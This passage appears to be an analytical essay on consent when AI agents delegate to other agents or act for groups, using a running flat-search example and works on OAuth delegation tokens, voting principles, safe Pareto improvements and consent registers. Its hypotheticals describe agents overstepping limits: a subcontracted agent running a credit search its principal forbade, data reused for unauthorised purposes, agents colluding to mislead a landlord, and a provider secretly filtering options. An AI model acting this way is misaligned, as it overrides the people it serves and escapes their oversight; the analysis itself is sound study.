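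Attenuation cannot stop meaning from changing, because the software compares permissions as they are written. Suppose Ana's agent records her permission as "credit check" and passes on exactly that. No agent in the chain adds a permission, but Ana meant a check that leaves no mark, and the last agent interprets the phrase to include checks that leave one. To catch this, the system would need separate entries for the two kinds of check and a rule that permission for one does not include the other. Ibrahim and Li say that the rules for which permissions include others differ from one field to another, and they leave a formal treatment of attenuation to later work.

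An agent can also use data for a new purpose without gaining any new permissions. Ana lets the negotiating agent read her payslips so that it can reassure landlords, but it uses them to work out how much more rent she could afford. An agent can also drop a duty when it passes on a narrower permission. If Ana asked for a message each evening listing who had received her documents, the negotiating agent may get access to fewer documents without being told that it has to report who receives them.

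### What a credential proves

The landlord and the credit-check company have a different problem, because they need to know whether an agent that contacts them acts for Ana. *Authenticated Delegation and Authorized AI Agents* (South, Marro et al., 2025) proposes a way for such outsiders to verify that they are dealing with an AI agent acting for a specific human, and that this human has given it the permissions it needs.

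The proposal extends OAuth 2.0 and OpenID Connect, standards that already let people sign in to one service with an account from another, or let a calendar app read an airline booking. Ana logs in with an identity provider and registers her agent there. She then signs a delegation token, a digital record that refers to her identity and the agent's. It lists what the agent may do, when the permission expires, and where to check whether she has cancelled it. The landlord's software can verify all this before replying.

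This would reduce the need for the doctrine of apparent authority, because a landlord would no longer have to judge from appearances whether an agent may sign. A landlord who skipped the check might also find it harder to claim he was reasonably misled, because he could have confirmed the agent's powers in a second.

The token proves less about Ana's state of mind. South and colleagues write that her signature should ensure that she "knowingly granted" the listed powers, but it shows only that someone with access to her key or account approved them. It cannot show that she read the request, that she was free to refuse it, or that she had the right to grant those powers. She would not have that right for a folder that includes Emil's bank statements, for example.

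Translating Ana's words into the token can also introduce errors. South and colleagues propose that a language model turn ordinary instructions into precise rules about which files and services an agent may use, and that the person approve those rules. In their example, a user allows access to a project's directories but not to its financial folders, and the model writes a rule denying access to "financials2023". If the rule names only that folder, it may not cover next year's. South and colleagues accept that people can overlook such errors, and that instructions go out of date as the task changes.

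For handovers between agents, they suggest that the receiving agent state precisely how it interprets its limits, for the user or the delegating agent to approve. This addresses the change of meaning that attenuation misses. Before doing anything, the credit-check agent would reply, "I will run a full search, which other lenders can see." But the reply has to reach someone who knows what Ana wanted. The negotiating agent never saw her message and would probably approve the search. Her own agent could compare the reply with her words.

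### Who answers for the last agent

Tomašev and colleagues hold that an agent remains accountable for its whole task, including any part it subcontracts. If Ana suffers a loss because of the credit check, she claims compensation from whoever is responsible for her own agent. That party can recover the money from whoever is responsible for the negotiating agent, who can in turn recover it from the credit-check company. Each claim is made under a contract between the two parties, so Ana does not have to identify a company she has never heard of. Software has no money of its own, so this works only if a person or company is financially responsible for every agent.

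Monitoring works similarly under the scheme. Ana's agent may be unable to observe the credit-check agent, perhaps because the negotiating agent's owner wants to keep its suppliers secret. The negotiating agent therefore supervises the credit-check agent and sends Ana's agent a signed report. In an example from Tomašev and colleagues, such a report records that a subtask is complete, with a quality score of 0.87 and five hours of computing time. A report like that could be accurate about the credit check without showing that Ana had forbidden it.

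*Security and Privacy in Agentic AI* (Jenkins, Kitkowska and colleagues, 2026) reports that a three-day workshop of 30 experts identified the same difficulty. A human supervisor may see only the final result when the important event happened in an earlier subtask, and another company may hold the logs. According to the paper, effective oversight requires, among other things, the authority to act and enough information to understand the situation. Ana might have the authority to stop the credit check but not know it was about to happen.

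Tomašev and colleagues also worry about agents that pass on any instruction that doesn't break an explicit rule. They want agents to stop and question requests that are permitted but ambiguous in context. For long chains, they propose "liability firebreaks", points at which an agent must either accept full liability for everything that happens further down the chain or stop and ask the human to renew its authority.

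If the negotiating agent's company accepts liability, Ana can get compensation for a lost car loan, but her credit was still searched against her instructions. Accepting liability does not supply consent, just as a driver's insurance does not give him permission to hit anyone. If the agent instead stops to ask her, her approval does count as consent, provided she can understand what she is approving. Otherwise her approval mostly moves the blame onto her. Tomašev and colleagues call this a "moral crumple zone", researcher Madeleine Elish's term for people who absorb liability without having real control.

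### Stopping a chain

Suppose Ana decides at ten on Wednesday to stay in her present flat, and tells her agent to stop everything. Her agent stops at once, but the negotiating agent checks for messages only once an hour, and its credit-check agent runs the search at 10:40. If consent can end without the other party noticing, as Dougherty and Ichikawa hold, the search ran without Ana's permission, even if she had allowed that kind of search on Monday.

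Haklidir does not model withdrawal, and describes sending a stop signal reliably through an active chain of robots as an open engineering problem. There are more ways to withdraw delegation from software agents. Ibrahim and Li's system checks every request against a current record of who has delegated what, so once Ana removes her delegation, all the agents that depended on it fail their next check. But if Dev has also delegated to the negotiating agent, and he and Ana can both open the group's shared folder, the agent can still read Ana's payslips there through his permission. To prevent this, she would have to remove the payslips or change who may open the folder.

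Where the companies share no such record, permissions can be set to expire automatically. *Who is the 'I' in AI?* (2026) gives the example of a user who lets an agent trade up to $50,000 between two set times, and who can cancel the permission before it expires if the agent misbehaves. Short permissions limit the damage when a cancellation fails to get through, but a three-week search with hourly permissions would require about 500 renewals. Ana will not approve that many by hand, and if her agent renews them automatically, the expiry protects her only if that agent has been told she has changed her mind.

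Stopping future acts does not undo earlier ones. If a landlord has already downloaded Ana's payslips, he keeps the copy after his access is cancelled. Under the GDPR, she can ask a company that relied on her consent to erase her data, and the company must normally notify any others it passed the data to. That helps if everyone complies, but a landlord may still remember her salary, and the record of the credit search stays on her file for some time.

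Haklidir's framework requires the person's direct consent just before any irreversible act, whatever the risk score. The same rule makes sense for a software agent about to disclose sensitive documents or leave a mark on someone's credit file. Disclosing a secret can be as final as throwing away someone's food, so physical irreversibility seems to separate robots from software agents less than Haklidir thinks.

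### Asking at every step, or agreeing to the rules

Ana could insist on approving every handover. She would then know which agent was about to receive what information, and could refuse before it was shared. But if her agent negotiates with twenty landlords and each negotiation involves two handovers, she gets forty requests, and the experiments with programmers suggest that she would soon approve them without much thought. She may also have no basis for judging an unfamiliar credit-check agent.

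Alternatively, Ana could agree in advance to rules for the whole chain. People do this when they hire a builder, knowing that he will choose the electrician. The homeowner doesn't have to meet the electrician, because she knows what sort of work he will do and that the builder will be responsible for it. Ana's consent to a chain can likewise be valid if she knows how far it may extend, what each agent may receive, and which company will be responsible for a mistake.

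Agreement to rules becomes a weaker form of consent as the chain of agents gets longer. Ana can have honest information about how well her own agent performs, but she usually has none about agents it hasn't hired yet. She can accept her agent's choice of subcontractor only if she has some reason to think it chooses well, and an agent that is good at finding flats may be poor at judging other agents. For this reason, Tomašev and colleagues suggest that an independent verifier approve some transfers of permission.

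The better arrangement combines advance rules with fresh requests for consent. Advance rules are enough for handovers that stay within Ana's stated limits and that she can reverse, such as asking another agent to compare commuting times. These rules should require each agent to forward her original words with the task, pass on any withdrawal of consent, and confirm its interpretation with an agent that has seen those words. Agents should ask her again when a handover would exceed her limits or do something she cannot undo. Under this arrangement, her agent could have hired the negotiating agent on Monday without interrupting her, if she had already agreed to such hires. The credit-check agent would have had to describe the full search before running it, and Ana's message already made clear whether she allowed it.

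## When one agent acts for many people

Suppose one agent now searches for all four flatmates. It finds a flat that Ana, Ben and Chloe want but Dev refuses. Spending limits and stop buttons do not settle what the agent may do next, because they are designed for one principal with one set of wishes. The group has to decide whose agreement the agent needs, and whether some of them can outvote the others.

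### Whose consent counts

Political theorists have a similar problem, because a democracy cannot hold a vote to find out who may vote. One answer is the all-affected principle, which says that everyone affected by a decision should have a say in it. In *The All-Affected Principle*, Fung and Gray (2024) trace it to a maxim in Justinian's code of Roman law, "What touches all similarly must be approved by all", and note that many people credit its modern use to the political scientist Robert Dahl.

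The philosopher Robert Goodin, in *Enfranchising all affected interests, and its alternatives*, takes the principle furthest. Whom a decision affects depends on which option wins, and that depends on who votes, so nobody can identify the affected people before deciding who gets a vote. Goodin therefore includes everyone the decision might affect. As Fung and Gray explain, this means giving people all over the world a vote, through representatives, on any decision that might affect their interests. The flat agent would have to consult the rival couple, the neighbours downstairs and every landlord it might turn down.

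The main rival to the all-affected principle is the all-subjected principle, which gives a say only to people who are subject to the decision. Andrić (2020) sets out one version, in which these are the people the decision legally binds. An example from Robert Nozick supports the narrower view. Four men propose to the same woman, and her answer will change all their lives, but nobody thinks the five of them should vote on whom she marries. Defenders of the all-affected principle can reply that it covers only collective decisions, but then they need some other way to tell which decisions are collective. *Why the all-affected principle is groundless* (2021) argues more generally that the usual reasons for the principle (protecting interests, self-government and welfare) all fail to explain why an affected person should have a right to take part.

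Guaranteeing the rent would both affect Emil and bind him, so both principles give him a say in whether he does it. They differ on the choice of flat. Suppose Emil has already agreed in writing to guarantee any twelve-month lease at up to £2,400 a month, and the agent is choosing between flats at £1,900 and £2,400. The all-affected principle gives him a say in that choice, because a default on the more expensive flat could cost him £500 a month more. On the narrower view, he already had his say when he set the limit.

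The narrower view seems right about permission. Emil's veto covers only his own obligation, so he can refuse to guarantee a lease but cannot stop the four from renting the flat with a different guarantor. Still, the four may choose a flat that raises his risk without giving him a chance to comment. Fung and Gray describe forms of influence that are weaker than a vote and would suit him, such as a right to speak or a requirement that the deciders review how their choice affects others. The agent could send Emil the shortlist and pass on his objections before anyone signs, which would take one message.

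*Who Should Decide?* (2024) lists a third view, the affinity principle, which gives a say to people who share a bond, such as nationality. It is little help here because Chloe's best friend may be closer to the group than Emil is, but she will not owe any of the rent.

### Giving more weight to those with more at stake

People who sign the same lease can have very different amounts at stake. *The All Affected Principle, and the Weighting of Votes* (Angell and Huseby, 2020) argues that a person's vote on a decision should grow in proportion to how much the decision affects them. Its example has three voters and three proposals, and the same pattern could arise in the flat search. Ana wants a flat that allows dogs, Ben needs a quiet room because he works nights, and Chloe needs a lift because of a bad knee. Each request matters a great deal to one of them and slightly inconveniences the other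 two. With one vote each, they reject all three requests by two to one. If each person's vote on their own request outweighs the other two votes combined, all three requests pass.

Angell and Huseby respond to the objection that rich people would get more votes because they have more property at stake. They argue that the amount of money involved does not measure the strength of an interest, and that autonomy matters more for people who have little of it. They reject Harry Brighouse and Marc Fleurbaey's proposal to adjust the weights directly according to how well off people are. Both views count against using rent shares as weights. Ana may pay four times as much as Dev because she chose the biggest room, while Dev may have nowhere else to live.

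### The Axiom of Consent as a formula

Farzulla combines stakes with a requirement of actual consent. The consenting share, q, is

q = (total stakes of those who consent) / (total stakes of everyone affected)

A decision is authorized at threshold θ if q ≥ θ. Under the Axiom of Consent, nobody should be bound by a commitment they did not authorize, so θ = 1 and every affected person has to agree. Farzulla treats lower thresholds, such as a majority or two-thirds, as relaxations that do not satisfy the axiom.

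Farzulla revised the preprint heavily in August 2026. *The Replicator-Optimization Mechanism* (2026), a companion paper, calls the version of 31 August "the authorization-focused version". An earlier, longer edition looked for a common description of resistance in politics, finance and computing, but Farzulla now says nobody has established one. The simulations that accompany the paper record no acts of authorization, so they do not test the rule, which is best read as a proposal with clear definitions.

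Let the stakes be Ana 40, Ben 30, Chloe 20 and Dev 10. Dev refuses the flat and the other three accept it.

| Who counts, and how much | q | At θ = 2/3 | At θ = 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| The four, by stake | 90/100 = 0.90 | Authorized | Not authorized |
| The four, equally | 3/4 = 0.75 | Authorized | Not authorized |
| The four by stake, plus Emil at 50, who has not agreed | 90/150 = 0.60 | Not authorized | Not authorized |

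Everyone's views are the same in every row, but at a threshold of two-thirds, the verdict depends on whether Emil counts, and for how much. If his stake is 35 or less, the lease still passes. If it is higher, the lease fails. Farzulla recommends calculating the margin, q − θ, under every plausible way of counting people and stakes. Here it ranges from about +0.23 to −0.07, so the group cannot say whether the lease is authorized until it decides how to count Emil.

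At θ = 1, anyone with a stake above zero has a veto, so Dev, with a stake of 10, can block the lease just as Ana can with 40. The axiom is therefore plausible only if the affected set contains just the people the decision would bind. Emil belongs in the set if the lease includes his guarantee, but not if the landlord accepts a larger deposit instead. The rival couple never belongs in it, because the lease would not bind them.

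### Hold-outs, exaggeration and rights

Requiring everyone's agreement lets one person withhold it to win concessions from the rest. Dev may like the flat and still refuse it until the others offer him the biggest room. James Buchanan and Gordon Tullock analysed this problem in *The Calculus of Consent* (1962), which Farzulla cites on the choice of thresholds. As a group requires more of its members to agree, each member runs less risk that the others will impose something harmful on her, but everyone spends more time bargaining. A sensible member would want the rule that minimises the combined burden of harm and bargaining, and that rule will differ from one decision to another. Any one of the four could book a viewing, since at worst it wastes a Saturday. The lease warrants unanimity because it makes each of them liable for the whole rent, and four people can reach agreement without much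 bargaining.

An AI agent may make reaching agreement easier still, since it can put a question to everyone at once and, overnight, work through dozens of ways to divide the rooms and the rent. On Buchanan and Tullock's reasoning, this is a reason to require wider agreement than groups could manage before. Hold-outs also have less power when the others can go on without them, as Ana, Ben and Chloe can by renting a smaller flat. The objection is much stronger when nobody can easily leave, for example when four owners share a leaking roof. Farzulla accepts that a majority may then have to decide, but insists that we should not say the fourth owner consented to the result.

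The formula also requires Ana's 40 and Dev's 10 to be amounts of the same thing. Ana may be worried about money, Chloe about stairs, and Dev about living too far from his daughter. Farzulla acknowledges that measuring stakes in money can leave out dignity, rights and irreversible harm, and that people's ratings of their own welfare have no common unit. If Dev rates the same stakes on a scale ten times larger, his 10 becomes 100 and q falls from 0.90 to 90/190, or about 0.47. Farzulla suggests testing several scales, and reporting the stakes separately if they do not fit on one. The group would then see that the flat suits Ana's budget and spares Chloe the stairs, but would take Dev too far from his daughter. They would still have to decide what to do, but the result would not depend on an arbitrary choice of scale.

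People can exaggerate their stakes on purpose too. Dev could block the lease at a two-thirds threshold by claiming a stake of 46 instead of 10. Farzulla would rely on exposure that others can check, such as each person's liability under the lease, perhaps with a cap. Economists have also designed rules that discourage exaggeration, for instance by charging anyone whose report changes the result for the loss this causes the others. Angell and Huseby describe and reject a third remedy, a voting scheme by Goodin and Ana Tanasoca that gives everyone the same total voting power to divide among all the decisions that affect them. Dev could not then claim that every decision is vital to him, but the scheme would be hard on a wheelchair user, for whom nearly every decision in a flat search may really be vital.

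People who hold most of the stakes may also agree to something that violates another person's rights. Suppose a landlord offers £100 off the rent in return for a copy of Chloe's medical records, and the other three accept. They hold 80% of the stakes, which passes a two-thirds threshold, but they cannot give away records that belong to her. Farzulla rules out such options before anyone counts the stakes, so that several small gains cannot add up to permission to infringe a right. The group needs a separate account of which rights to protect, because the formula does not provide one.

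One of them is surely Dev's right not to owe rent under a lease he refused. The agent therefore isn't entitled to sign for him at a q of 0.90, whatever threshold the other three prefer, unless he agreed beforehand to go along with the majority.

### Agreeing on the rules first

Before the search begins, all four might agree that any three of them can choose the flat, as long as it has a lift and costs no more than £2,400. Dev's refusal on Friday would then be a losing vote under a rule he had accepted. Buchanan and Tullock defend majority rule in much this way, arguing that people who do not yet know which side they will be on can all have reason to accept a rule that will sometimes go against them. The four would have actually agreed to the rule, so their consent would not be hypothetical.

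If people try to avoid such rules by each having an agent of their own and letting the agents work things out, control or cooperation can still fail. *Cooperation and Control in Delegation Games* (Sourbut, Hammond and Wood, 2024) describes both failures in games where each principal has one agent and only the agents act. A failure of control occurs when an agent does not act as its principal would want. A failure of cooperation occurs when the agents work badly together, even if each one serves its principal faithfully. Either failure may come from conflicting aims or from a lack of skill.

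In their example, two self-driving cars choose between a motorway, worth 6 to each, and a coast road, worth 2. If both take the same road, congestion reduces each car's payoff by 3 on the motorway or 2 on the coast road. Suppose each car acts exactly on its passenger's preferences. The motorway is then better for each car whatever the other does, so both take it and each gets 3. If one had taken the coast road, they would have got 6 and 2, a higher average. Sourbut and colleagues prove that in some games, agents under perfect control waste almost all the welfare their principals could have had. So even if Ana and Dev each validly authorize an agent that serves them perfectly, the two agents may produce a result that both regret.

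Sourbut and colleagues show that if the agents also cooperate perfectly, the result is Pareto-optimal for the principals, meaning that nobody could do better without somebody else doing worse. This is a weak standard, since a result can be Pareto-optimal even when Ana gets everything she wants and Dev gets nothing. To achieve the highest total welfare, the agents must also correctly represent the relative strength of their principals' preferences, which again requires comparing stakes. A single agent working for all four would avoid the congestion but would still have to make that comparison.

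### Safe Pareto improvements

A rule is easier to accept if it cannot leave anyone worse off than they would be without it. In *Safe Pareto Improvements for Delegated Game Playing*, Oesterheld and Conitzer (2021) look for changes to agents' instructions that are certain to leave every principal at least as well off, however the agents would otherwise have played. In their main example, two countries claim the same desert, and war results if both send an army. The same payoffs fit a quarrel between Ana and Dev over the biggest bedroom. Each one's agent can either insist on the room, threatening to pull out of the lease, or yield. Ana's payoff comes first in each cell.

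| | Dev's agent insists | Dev's agent yields |
|---|---|---|
| **Ana's agent insists** | −3, −3 | 2, 0 |
| **Ana's agent yields** | 0, 2 | 1, 1 |

If both insist, both pull out and everyone loses the flat. If both yield, Ana and Dev swap rooms halfway through the year.

Ana and Dev could avoid a clash by tossing a coin for the room at the start, which is worth 1 to each on average. But if Ana is confident that Dev's agent will yield, she expects to get 2 and will turn down the coin toss. Dev may be equally confident that Ana's agent will yield. Sauerberg and Oesterheld (2026) explain in *Expanding and Evaluating the Applicability of Safe Pareto Improvements* that this kind of disagreement about what would happen by default can prevent people from agreeing on any particular deal.

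Oesterheld and Conitzer's solution is to leave the bargaining alone and change only what a clash leads to. In the bedroom case, Ana and Dev would each give their agent these instructions:

1. Do not pull out of the lease.
2. Bargain as you would have done, treating a clash as if it still cost 3.
3. If both agents insist, toss a coin for the room.
4. Follow these instructions only if the other agent has the same ones.

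Without the last instruction, an agent that kept its threat could take the room from one that had given its threat up. With the instruction, both agents face the same table as before and should play the same way. The result changes in only one of the four cells, where Ana and Dev each get 1 on average instead of −3, and even the loser of the toss gets 0.

Neither person has to estimate how likely a clash was. If they wanted an estimate, they could use the game's only symmetric equilibrium, in which each agent insists a quarter of the time and neither would gain by changing its play alone. The agents would then clash one time in sixteen, and the new instructions would raise each person's average payoff from 0.75 to 1.

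The guarantee depends on two assumptions. The agents must never choose an action when another would be better for them whatever the other agent does, and they must play games with the same structure in the same way. The second assumption is doubtful for an agent built on a language model. If it knows that a clash leads only to a coin toss, it may insist more often, despite its instructions to treat the clash as a disaster. If Dev's agent would have yielded without the agreement but now insists, Ana gets a coin toss for a room she would otherwise have won, so the agreement has made her worse off.

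A later paper, *Safe Pareto Improvements for Expected Utility Maximizers in Program Games* (2024), describes a variation called renegotiation, in which the agents run their ordinary programs and, only if the result would be wasteful, replace it with a better one. *Promises Made, Promises Kept* (Sauerberg and Oesterheld, 2025) studies another variation, based on promises that people can check afterwards by looking at what happened, such as a promise never to take a certain action. Ana could much more easily check whether Dev's agent had threatened to pull out than how bad the agent considered a clash to be.

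In Sauerberg and Oesterheld's newer paper, the parties can pay each other. In one of its games, each side gets −9 if they clash. If the second side backs down, the first gets 5 and the second gets 1. The second side could also concede completely, but that would give the first side 8 and itself nothing, so it never does so unprompted. If the first side promises to pay it 3 for conceding completely, the first still gets 5 and the second gets 3 instead of 1. Other commitments of this sort raise the payoffs from a clash to −2 each. In tests on randomly generated games, allowing payments made such improvements substantially more common. Ana and Dev could easily pay each other by adjusting their shares of the rent.

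### When the principals have different beliefs

A single agent that acts for everyone avoids conflict between agents, but it still has to decide how much priority to give each person. A theorem by the economist John Harsanyi supports giving each person's welfare a fixed weight and maximizing the weighted sum. *Servant of Many Masters* (Critch and Russell, 2017) shows that this is not generally Pareto-optimal when people have different beliefs about the world.

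In the paper's example, Alice and Bob have a robot that will divide a cake. Each of them values a whole cake at 30, half a cake at 20 and no cake at 0. Alice is 90% sure that the cake will be red, Bob is 90% sure that it will be green, and neither cares about the colour. If the robot always splits the cake, each gets 20. If it instead gives the whole cake to Alice when it is red and to Bob when it is green, each expects 0.9 × 30 = 27. Both therefore prefer the second policy, which is in effect a bet on the colour. A robot that gives fixed weights to Alice's and Bob's preferences cannot follow that policy.

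Critch and Russell prove that to be Pareto-optimal, an agent must judge what is good for each principal by that principal's own beliefs, and must set its priorities as follows:

priority of principal i ∝ wᵢ × Pᵢ(what the agent has observed)

Here wᵢ is the principal's starting weight, and Pᵢ is the probability the principal assigned to the observations. If Alice and Bob each start with a weight of 0.5, a red cake changes Alice's weight to 0.5 × 0.9 = 0.45 and Bob's to 0.5 × 0.1 = 0.05, so she now has nine times his priority. If both had made the same prediction, their relative weights would not have changed, and Harsanyi's fixed weights would be correct.

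Small differences in foresight accumulate. Suppose Ana and Ben start with equal weights but disagree about where rents are heading, and each week Ana assigns a 60% chance to what then happens while Ben assigns it 40%. After five weeks, Ana has 1.5⁵, or about 7.6, times Ben's priority, which is 88% of their combined total. If they then want different flats, the agent will usually choose hers because she forecast rents better, even though Ben needs a quiet room as much as he did at the start.

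The theorem identifies policies that no alternative could improve on for everyone at once, judged by what each person believed at the start. It doesn't show that these policies are fair, and the agreement behind them may count for less than it seems to. Alice and Bob's payoffs add up to 40 if the robot splits the cake, but only 30 if they bet, whatever the colour. They both like the bet only because each thinks the other is wrong. The philosopher and economist Philippe Mongin called this kind of agreement "spurious unanimity". Critch and Russell assume that Alice and Bob each know what the other believes and still do not want to change their minds. That may not be true of Ana and Ben, in which case they should compare their reasons before an agent turns their disagreement into a bet.

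### Whether agreement in advance binds the loser

If the cake turns out to be red, Bob gets nothing and may well want to go back on the deal. Critch and Russell acknowledge that such contracts help only if the principals are still willing to uphold them after the bets are settled.

There is a good case for holding Bob to the bet. He knew the terms, he would have kept the whole cake if it had been green, and Alice gave up a guaranteed half for a chance at all of it. If losers could always withdraw, nobody could make a bet that both sides wanted.

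This argument works for Bob because he knew exactly what he could lose. But suppose Ben signed up for "a shared assistant that treats everyone fairly". Few people would take that to mean an assistant that gives less and less weight to whoever forecasts badly. Ben consented to the shift in priority only if someone explained it to him, preferably with numbers like those above.

Even if Ben understood the rule, losing one choice of flat is different from losing influence over everything the agent does later. The lease the agent has already signed binds him, because it was within the limits he accepted. But if his priority keeps falling, the agent may eventually make commitments in his name while giving his interests almost no weight, because of something he agreed to in March. He should be able to withdraw from future decisions at a cost he can afford. The group could also limit how far the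 weights may move, or keep the bet separate from the agent. For example, Ana and Ben could bet £50 on next month's rents. Critch and Russell suggest that making the bets in a contract more explicit might make the contract more attractive to both sides.

The same limits apply to majority voting. If Dev agreed that any three of them could choose a flat at up to £2,400, he has to accept their choice of a flat at £2,300 even if he dislikes it. If the three then vote to raise the limit to £3,000, they need his consent again, because he didn't agree to let them change the limit. The person who lost the coin toss over the bedroom has less to complain about than Ben or Dev, since she would have lost the flat without the agreement.

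### What the group owes to outsiders

A change can be a Pareto improvement for a group and still harm people outside it, because the calculation includes only the members' payoffs. Suppose two groups of tenants want the same flat, and their agents agree to toss a coin for it instead of bidding against each other. Both groups avoid a bidding war, but the landlord gets a lower rent. If he asked for independent bids, the agents have misled him, and the tenants' agreement with each other does not give the agents permission to do that. Businesses that rig bids this way usually break competition law.

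Other outsiders lose something they had no claim to, so the group does not need their agreement. If Ana's and Dev's agents had clashed over the bedroom, the flat would have gone back on the market and the rival couple might have got it. The new instructions remove that chance, but the couple had no right to benefit from a quarrel between strangers.

Emil has a much stronger position, because the group's rules can change what he may have to pay. If he agreed to guarantee one particular flat at £1,900, a majority vote for another at £2,400 does not transfer his guarantee to it. If he agreed to guarantee any lease up to £2,400, the vote may commit him, but the four should have told him how they would choose.

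They should also tell Emil if the group changes. Suppose Dev leaves and the other three take the £2,400 flat without him. Each would owe £800 a month instead of £600, which makes it more likely that Emil will have to pay. The rent is still within his limit, but he agreed to guarantee four tenants, so the agent needs to ask him again before the three sign.

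## How to find where consent is missing

Suppose the agent doesn't ask Emil again, and Ana, Ben and Chloe move into the £2,400 flat with his old guarantee attached to the lease. They pay the rent on time, Emil hears nothing about it, and nobody complains. There is still a consent deficit, meaning a point at which a decision needed someone's valid consent and did not have it. Waiting for someone to object would not reveal this deficit.

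### Silence and conflict

People may stay quiet without agreeing. Dev may accept a flat he dislikes because he has nowhere else to live, and Chloe may be afraid to turn down a flat her boss owns. Emil does not know there is anything to object to.

Silence is stronger evidence of agreement when fewer unwilling people would also stay silent. Suppose 95% of willing people say nothing. If refusing takes one tap, perhaps only 20% of unwilling people say nothing, so silence is decent evidence of agreement. If people could lose their home or job by refusing, the figure might be 90%, and silence is then almost no evidence. Emil would stay silent whatever he thought, so his silence isn't evidence that he agrees.

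For this reason, Farzulla would identify the affected people in advance by what they stand to lose, rather than afterwards by who complains. But a critic could then interpret any calm as hidden resentment. Farzulla accepts that this would make the theory impossible to refute, and asks for separate evidence of the disagreement or of whatever suppresses it. For Dev, that could mean finding out whether he has anywhere else to go, or asking him in private.

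Conflict is no more reliable as a sign of a deficit. If Dev agreed that any three of them could choose the flat, he authorized the rule, even if he complains bitterly about losing the vote. Four people who all approved the procedure can still argue for a week because no flat they can afford has both a lift and a quiet street. A system that ignores everyone's wishes may also run without conflict. A quarrel is a good reason to check for a deficit, but it does not show that one exists.

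### A register of decisions

Farzulla proposes checking each point of decision separately, in a register with seven lines: who sets the agenda, who draws up the options, who selects one, who carries it out, who monitors this, who hears appeals, and who can revise the arrangement. Each line records who was in control and of what, who was affected, and how much they had at stake. It also records which act authorized the control, its scope and expiry, how much agreement the rule required, and what happens if someone refuses or breaks the terms.

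Suppose all four flatmates wrote on 1 June that the agent could search until 30 June and sign a twelve-month lease, at up to £2,400 a month, on any flat they all approved. Emil agreed in writing to guarantee such a lease. The agent showed them five flats, all four chose the same one, and the agent signed on 20 June. Before any of this, the provider's software had removed every flat whose landlord did not pay it a commission, and the provider told nobody. The register would then look roughly like this, leaving out stakes and thresholds:

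| Point of decision | In control | Affected | Authorizing act | Scope and expiry | Remedy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Agenda: whether to look for a flat together | The four | The four | Their messages of 1 June | One search, until 30 June | Anyone can drop out before signing |
| Options: which flats they see | The provider | The four and Emil | None | None | None, since nobody knows |
| Selection: which flat they take | The four | The four and Emil | Approval by all four; Emil's guarantee | £2,400, twelve months | Any of the four can refuse |
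| Implementation: signing | The agent | The four and Emil | The messages of 1 June | The approved flat, until 30 June | A claim against the provider |
| Monitoring: checking the agent's work | Ana | The four and Emil | All five asked her to | Until 30 June | The others can ask for the reports |
| Appeal: hearing complaints | A mediator | The four and Emil | All five named her | Disputes about this lease | Court |
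| Revision: changing the terms | The four | The four and Emil | All five agreed how to make changes | Until the lease ends | No change without Emil's agreement |

The group voted unanimously for one of the five flats, but they did not authorize the provider to leave other flats off the shortlist. Their vote does not supply that authorization, though an auditor who looked only at the vote would report unanimous consent. Six of the seven lines contain an act of authorization, so an overall score would be 86%, which understates the problem because the shortlist shaped everything that came after it. Farzulla therefore recommends reporting a verdict for each line and not combining them.

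The second column can be hard to fill in. Suppose the app signs at six o'clock unless someone taps "stop", and sends the alert at five to six, while Ben is driving. The rules give him a veto. To find out whether he had any control, Farzulla would ask whether the outcome would have changed if Ben had wanted something different and everything else had stayed the same. It would not have, so whoever chose the deadline and the default had the control instead of Ben.

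The register can also record emergency decisions made without someone's consent. If a landlord wants an answer within the hour and Chloe is on a plane, the other three may reasonably have the agent pay a refundable deposit without her. The entry should then say that Chloe had not agreed, not that the group consented. It should also state why the others went ahead, when the exception ends, and how Chloe can undo the decision after she lands.

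### What kind of deficit it is

A blank or doubtful line can mean several things, and Farzulla distinguishes three.

- **Classification failure:** the evidence is clear, and the rule was not met. The lease needed all four tenants' agreement, and Dev wrote "no".
- **Measurement failure:** the evidence cannot show whether the rule was met. Somebody tapped "accept" on Ben's phone at 14:02, but Chloe had borrowed the phone that afternoon and neither of them remembers the message.
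- **Scope failure:** someone gave genuine consent, and someone else used it for another purpose, for longer, or further down a chain of agents than it covered. Emil guaranteed a lease for four tenants, and the agent attached his guarantee to a lease for three.

Each case calls for a different response. The agent must not bind Dev unless he changes his mind. Somebody should ask Ben what he wants now, because the matter can't be settled from the old record. Emil has to decide whether to guarantee three tenants. Readers couldn't work out what to do next from a report that scored all these cases "low consent".

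The list leaves out consent that is on record but invalid. If Chloe said yes because she feared her boss, the register contains a clear act that satisfies the rule and stays within its scope. Farzulla acknowledges that a recorded act does not show that the person was informed, competent or free from pressure, and leaves those conditions to other theories. An auditor who uses the register to find places where consent was never requested therefore needs another column for those conditions, to avoid missing many cases where it was obtained unfairly.

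### Five ways for delegated authority to fail

The engineers Bucci, Caballero and Karp have drawn up a similar list for software in *Threat Model for Delegated Authority in AI-Mediated Systems*, a draft for the Decentralized Identity Foundation, which develops digital identity standards. It describes failures that can happen without a break-in, when everything works as designed but the agent keeps acting after the reason for its authority has changed or gone.

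They compare this to a known security flaw in which a program checks a file and an attacker swaps the file before the program opens it. The check was correct at the time but no longer applies. Similarly, software may confirm on Monday that Ana's agent has permission to send her payslips, and still rely on that check on Friday, after she has found a flat.

The last column of the table, which is not theirs, gives the closest match among Farzulla's three failures.

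| Authority is not properly... | What goes wrong | In the flat search | Closest match |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bounded | It is wider than the task needs, or has no end | Ana opens her whole mailbox to the agent, with no end date | None, if she really agreed to this |
| Attested | No adequate record links the act to the permission behind it | There is a signed lease, but nobody can tell whose instruction led to it | Measurement |
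| Enforced | Software checks the permission at the start but not when the agent acts | The agent sends payslips after the search is over | Scope |
| Authenticated | Software mistakes who is acting, or treats proof of identity as proof of permission | Someone with Ben's password approves the lease | Classification |
| Interpreted | The agent carries out a valid instruction in a way the person did not intend | "Get it sorted" leads to a signed lease | Scope |

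People can validly agree to give an agent broad powers, so unbounded authority doesn't match any of the failures Farzulla describes. But it makes scope failures much harder to find, because an auditor has no limit to check the agent's acts against.

An attacker can also exploit a missing link between an act and the permission for it. Bucci and colleagues describe a deployed system that signed permissions and requests as separate documents, which let an attacker attach a different request to a valid set of permissions. The engineers fixed this by covering both documents with one signature, so replacing either would invalidate the signature.

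Each of the five failures concerns what happens to a permission somebody gave, so none covers a person whom nobody asked. An agent could avoid all five by doing exactly what Ana authorized, even if that included signing Emil up as guarantor without his knowledge. To catch that, an auditor has to start with the people affected, as Farzulla does.

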